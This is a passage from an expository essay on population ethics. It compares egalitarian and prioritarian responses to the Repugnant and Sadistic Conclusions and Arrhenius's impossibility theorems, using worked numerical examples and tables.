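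So the level-dependent view can give priority to the bottom pair in Segall's example, provided gaps at low levels are bad enough. It is harder to say why equality should be worth less at the bottom, except to avoid repugnant equality. Arrhenius and Mosquera do not discuss the example or the argument from shares in their 2022 paper.

Like any upper bound on the value of equal pairs, the ceiling brings back the Repellant Conclusion, here at low levels of welfare. In the linear version with e = 0.9 and a ceiling of 40, a population with 16,000 people at level 1 and 16,000 at level 2 has an egalitarian value of about −25.6 million, which is worse than the value of about −24.9 million for 500 people at level 1 and 500 at level 1,000. Treating a gap of 1 as rough equality would fix this example, but the problem would return in a large enough population with gaps slightly larger than 1. A ceiling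 on the badness of small gaps would also help, but further complaints among the badly off, which egalitarians usually think matter most, would then eventually count for almost nothing.

### Making people equal and making equal people

Segall's explanation is that making a society equal has value, but creating people who are equal to each other does not. Jan Narveson, a philosopher who wrote about population in the 1960s and 1970s, took a similar view of happiness, holding that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Segall credits Mosquera as the first to discuss this distinction for equality.

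Arrhenius and Mosquera added a reply to this kind of objection in the journal version of their paper. They concede that positive egalitarianism is not person-affecting, meaning that it ignores whether the people in an outcome already exist or would exist anyway. But they expect a person-affecting version to have strongly counterintuitive consequences, because in their view every attempt at a person-affecting version of total utilitarianism has had them.

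In a footnote they consider a compromise on which equality might give us some reason to create equal people, but never a decisive one, while the reason against creating people in unequal relations would often be decisive. They think positive egalitarians could accept this, and leave the details for later work.

The failure of person-affecting theories does little to weaken Segall's position, because he doesn't need such a theory. Negative egalitarianism already distinguishes removing inequality from adding people who are equally well off. Raising the worse-off person in (1, 2) to make (2, 2) removes an unequal pair and is an improvement, while adding two more people at 2 makes no difference to egalitarian value. Neither verdict depends on who exists in which outcome.

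But negative egalitarianism also has strange implications about creating people. If exact equality of welfare is very rare, almost every birth adds unequal pairs, so the view implies an egalitarian reason against almost every birth. It also implies that no population could be better, in terms of equality, than an empty world or a world with one inhabitant. A positive egalitarian can rank a world of many equally happy people above both.

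## Equality and priority in the overall ranking of populations

Most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, so they need a population axiology, a theory that ranks populations of any size all things considered. The known axiologies all have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Perhaps they go wrong because they leave out equality, or because they don't give priority to people who are badly off. Arrhenius's 2009 chapter "Egalitarianism and Population Change" examines whether taking equality into account can help avoid these consequences.

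### How equality seems to help

One argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, a close relative of what Parfit called the Mere Addition Paradox, starts with ten people at level 100. Adding 990 people at level 1 is a mere addition, so it doesn't seem to make things worse. The thousand people now have 1,990 units of welfare, very unevenly spread. It would surely be better if they had 2 units each, since there would be more welfare, equally shared. So a thousand people at level 2 are better than ten people at level 100, and similar steps lead from any other population of very happy people to a larger one at a much lower level.

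An egalitarian can object that the addition creates 9,900 unequal pairs, each with a gap of 99, and that this might be bad enough to make the larger population worse than the original ten. Arrhenius grants a prima facie case for this solution, according to Gosseries and Meyer in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, their introduction to the volume that contains the chapter. But he then constructs another paradox from weaker conditions and argues that equality cannot solve it.

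Even in the simpler case, the egalitarian has blocked only one argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Both populations in that conclusion are perfectly equal, so TD, AD and the Gini coefficient are zero in each. The badness of inequality therefore gives no reason to prefer ten people at 100 to 1,001 people at 1. Anyone who ranks equal populations by their total welfare reaches the Repugnant Conclusion, however much they dislike inequality. Positive egalitarianism strengthens the case for the larger population, because it has far more pairs of equally well-off people.

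Torbjörn Tännsjö, a self-described "hard-nosed total utilitarian", argues in *Egalitarianism and the Putative Paradoxes of Population Ethics* (2008) that egalitarians of various kinds should find the Repugnant Conclusion as acceptable as total utilitarians do. He writes that when he doubts total utilitarianism, the egalitarian objection comes to mind first. He is right that a dislike of inequality is no reason to reject the conclusion. But egalitarians may have other reasons, for example that no number of barely worthwhile lives can make up for the loss of excellent ones, and their egalitarianism does not require them to rank populations in which everyone is equally well off by total welfare.

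### What it costs to count inequality

A simple formula shows what happens when inequality counts against a population in the overall ranking. It is only an illustration, and Arrhenius does not propose it:

value = total welfare − 0.1 × TD

| Population | Total welfare | TD | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The same, plus ten people at 2 | 120 | 800 | 40 |
| The same, plus one person at −1 | 99 | 110 | 88 |

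So it is better to add one person whose life is not worth living than ten people whose lives are worth living. The ten newcomers at level 2 have better lives than the person at −1, but they form a hundred unequal pairs with the original people, while the person at −1 forms only ten. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) used the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for the claim that, when the original people are unaffected, it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

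The formula also goes wrong when a population grows by copying, because TD rises with the square of population size while total welfare rises only in proportion to it. Five people at 10 and five at 9 have a value of 92.5. With 195 people at each level, total welfare is 3,705, but TD is 38,025 and the value is −97.5. All 390 people have good lives and differ only slightly in welfare, yet the formula ranks this population below a single person at −1. With a lower weight on TD, the same problem arises at a larger population size.

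Subtracting TD divided by the number of people fixes this, and is the same as multiplying total welfare by one minus the Gini coefficient. The penalty for inequality then grows at the same rate as welfare. But the Sadistic Conclusion remains, because adding the ten people at 2 now gives a value of 80, while adding the one at −1 gives 89.

The 2009 paradox uses Weak Non-Sadism, a much weaker condition than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. As Gosseries and Meyer report it, the condition requires only that there be some negative welfare level, however low, and some number of lives at that level, however large, such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives. The formula with 0.1 × TD still fails. Starting from ten people at level 10, adding 3,501 people at level 2 gives a value of −20,906, which is worse than the −20,900 from adding a hundred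 people at −100. The Gini version does better here, since it never gives a negative value to a population in which everyone has positive welfare.

But both versions fail another of the paradox's conditions, Weak Quality Addition. This condition requires that, for any existing population, adding some perfectly equal group with very high welfare is at least as good as adding any group with very low positive welfare, however large. Caring about inequality can make this harder to meet. Suppose ten people at level 1 already exist. Each person added at 100 contributes 100 units of welfare but also forms ten unequal pairs with a gap of 99, which subtracts 99 units on the TD formula, leaving a net gain of 1. Each person added at level 1 also contributes 1 and creates no inequality, so adding eleven people at level 1 is better than adding ten at 100.

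### Priority instead of equality

Prioritarians avoid some of these problems because they don't compare people with one another. In *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, Holtug (2007) defines prioritarianism as the view that an outcome is better the larger its sum of weighted benefits, where a benefit has more weight the worse off its recipient is. The weight depends only on the recipient's absolute level, so a prioritarian would give the same extra weight to helping the person at 10 in (10, 20) if the person at 20 did not exist. In the simple total version, every life worth living adds value and every life not worth living subtracts it, so the Sadistic Conclusion does not follow.

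Total prioritarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and it requires fewer people with low welfare than total utilitarianism does. Suppose that a life with positive welfare contributes the square root of its welfare. (Negative levels need a different function.) A hundred people at level 100 contribute 10 each, or 1,000 together, so 1,001 people at level 1 are better. Total utilitarianism would require 10,001 people at level 1. The population of 1,001 is better even though it has only about a tenth of the total welfare of the original hundred, which Holtug calls the super-repugnant conclusion.

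When priority applies to new people, the first units of welfare in a life carry the most weight, and creating a person adds such units. With square-root weighting, creating someone at level 10 adds about 3.2 to the population's value, while raising an existing person from 10 to 20 adds about 1.3.

Holtug concluded in 1999 that total utilitarianism was the more plausible view in population ethics. He now thinks this was a mistake, partly because prioritarianism does better with lives that are not worth living. Both views imply that a huge number of people with welfare just below zero can be worse than ten billion people in extreme misery, but the number must be larger under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the deepest misery. Prioritarianism also implies that preventing a life at −10 is better than creating one at 10. Many people feel that some asymmetry of this kind exists, and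 it weakens the prioritarian case for population growth, since some of the people added would have lives not worth living. Holtug also observes that the Repugnant Conclusion seems less repugnant when both populations are much better off, for example when one has excellent lives and the other ecstatic ones, and he thinks priority for the worse off helps explain why.

These points may show that prioritarianism is better than total utilitarianism, but they do not make it easier to accept that a population of 1,001 people at level 1 is better than one of a hundred people at level 100.

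### Limiting priority to the same people

A natural response is to apply priority only to people who exist in both outcomes and total utilitarianism to everyone else. Holtug considers this combined view and shows that it ranks outcomes inconsistently. With square-root weighting, it is better for the same two people to have (37, 37) than (64, 16). Replacing the second person with someone else at 37 doesn't change how good the first outcome is, so it should still be better than (64, 16). But if we compare (64, 16) directly with this new outcome, the second person differs, so total utilitarianism applies to that position and counts a gain of 21 in moving to the new outcome. The first person loses 27. If each unit of that loss counts for at least as much as it does for a utilitarian, (64, 16) is better.

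Parfit thought that prioritarian principles do not apply at all when different people would exist, and that we need other principles for those cases. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, argues that this does not save prioritarians from favouring less welfare spread over more people. A version of his argument goes as follows:

- For the same two people, (50, 49) is better than (100, 1), because the worse-off person gains nearly as much as the other loses.
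- Suppose that spreading welfare thinly is never desirable, so that one person at 100 is at least as good as (50, 49).
- Then one person at 100 is better than (100, 1), and adding somebody with a life worth living has made things worse.

An egalitarian can accept the last step because the new person introduces inequality. A prioritarian can't explain it this way, since the new person's life is worth living, the other person is unaffected, and on the prioritarian view it doesn't matter how the two compare. Francis concludes that prioritarians must accept welfare diffusion, take a radical step such as denying that "better than" is transitive, or give up their view.

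Egalitarians can reject mere additions, but if they do so because of inequality, they risk the Sadistic Conclusion. Prioritarians avoid that risk when they count every worthwhile life in a population's favour, but this leads them to the super-repugnant conclusion.

### An upper limit on the value of a life

Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, also finds the simplest form of prioritarianism untenable when populations vary, and proposes revised versions. Stroppa proposes a more recent revision in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, and is more worried about tiny populations than enormous ones. On most axiologies, for any population there is a better one of a single person with sufficiently high welfare. This holds for total and average utilitarianism, and for the square-root version of prioritarianism, since square roots grow without limit.

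Stroppa's remedy is to let the moral value of a person's welfare approach, but never reach, an upper limit. Suppose the limit is 1, a life at level 0 has no value, and each additional 10 units of welfare halves the remaining distance to 1. A life at level 10 is then worth 0.5, a life at 20 is worth 0.75, and a life at 100 is worth about 0.999. Two people at level 10 are together worth 1, more than any single life can be worth.

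Stroppa's version implies a kind of absolute priority. Raising somebody from 10 to 11 adds about 0.033. A person at 50 is within 0.031 of the limit, so no benefit to that person, however large, could matter as much as that one unit. Stroppa replies that ordinary prioritarians already accept something similar. With square-root weighting, one unit for a person at 10 outweighs a hundred units for a person at 110,000. But a large enough benefit to the person at 110,000 would still outweigh that unit, which Stroppa's version rules out for the person at 50. Stroppa argues that an axiology must accept some condition of this type to avoid the single-person result.

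The limit does not help with the Repugnant Conclusion. In this example, 1,492 people at level 1 are better than a hundred people at 100. Stroppa agrees that the total version is therefore unpromising, and suggests combining the limit with other theories, such as one on which a life counts in a population's favour only if its welfare is above a positive critical level. But critical levels bring back the Sadistic Conclusion. With ordinary welfare and a critical level of 10, adding twenty people at level 5 counts as a loss of 100, while adding one person at −50 counts as a loss of only 60. Stroppa doesn't endorse any of these combinations and accepts that they have the same problems as the theories they combine.

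### The impossibility theorems

It is no accident that each repair causes damage somewhere else. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no axiology based only on people's welfare can meet three conditions while avoiding three conclusions. The conditions are these:

- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the original people, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
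- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority:** for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

The conclusions to avoid are the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and what Arrhenius calls the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The third is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Even people who give equality no special weight would normally reject this, since the equal population also has more welfare.

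Theories that avoid one of these problems run into another. Arrhenius discusses two proposals that compromise between total and average welfare, by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Theodore Sider, along with several other theories:

| Theory | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The Repugnant Conclusion |
| Ng's theory, where average welfare counts for more in larger populations, up to a limit | The Sadistic Conclusion. If one person at 100 exists, adding one person at −1 can be better than adding two at 1 |
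| Sider's theory, where each person's positive welfare counts for less the more people are better off | The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. If each weight is half the one before, (13, 6) beats (10, 10) |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | The Sadistic Conclusion |
| Maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person | A violation of Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, because one life just below zero outweighs any number of excellent ones |

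Not everyone regards the last result as a fault. Knutsson (2024), who denies that population ethics is especially difficult, rejects the assumption that gains to well-off people can outweigh someone else's negative welfare.

Egalitarians have their own reasons to question some of the conditions. If half of a population of forty people at level 10 rise to 11 and the other half to 100, Dominance implies that the change is better. On the formula with 0.1 × TD, however, the value drops from 400 to −1,340, because the new inequality outweighs everyone's gain. The Gini version violates Addition. Adding ten people at 2 to ten people at 10 lowers the value, but adding a thousand people at 1 instead raises it from 100 to about 1,011, because almost everyone is then equal and total welfare is much higher.

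Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, offers a theorem with weaker conditions, which leaves less room for such objections. It doesn't use the Addition condition, and three of its five conditions concern equality and priority. In plain words, they are:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
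- **Non-Elitism:** suppose one person is slightly above some level of welfare and others are below it. If there are enough of them, it is at least as good for all of these people to be at that level.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** a slight loss to one person, however badly off, can be made up for if enough other people have very high welfare instead of very low positive welfare.

Egalitarian Dominance does not apply to the case of the forty people, because the better-off population there is unequal. Non-Elitism should appeal to both egalitarians and prioritarians, since it lets gains for many worse-off people outweigh a slight loss to one better-off person. General Non-Extreme Priority sets only a loose limit on priority. The other two conditions are Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition. Arrhenius uses Weak Quality Addition instead of a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, because some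 philosophers accept that conclusion and he considers Weak Quality Addition logically weaker and more convincing. No axiology satisfies all five conditions.

### Adding more values

In *Précis Population Ethics* (2017), Arrhenius concludes that these theorems are a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not only for theories on which nothing but welfare matters. Someone who also values liberty, for example, could object that a population with less welfare is better because its members are freer. Arrhenius answers that we can restrict the comparisons to populations that are equally good in every respect other than welfare. The conditions then apply to those populations and contradict each other again.

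Arrhenius takes more seriously the idea that some populations are incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The 2000 theorem assumes that any two populations can be compared. This assumption may be false if there are several values and no exact way to weigh them against each other. But Arrhenius sees no good reason for incomparability when only welfare differs, and he refers to a theorem in his 1999 dissertation that doesn't need the assumption. He has continued to work on the theorems' significance, and the Institute for Futures Studies lists a September 2025 talk by him called "Impossibility Theorems and Moral Justification".

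His answer about liberty does not carry over to equality of welfare. Two populations can have different levels of welfare and the same degree of liberty, but we cannot change who has how much welfare without changing some facts about equality. For the same reason, though, the theorems already cover any egalitarian theory based only on welfare levels. An egalitarian who holds such a theory has to reject one of the conditions, and could appeal to inequality to reject Weak Quality Addition, as in the case where adding people at 100 to ten people at 1 creates large gaps. But rejecting that condition means preferring a vast number of barely worthwhile lives to any number of excellent ones, which is the kind of result that equality was supposed to help avoid.
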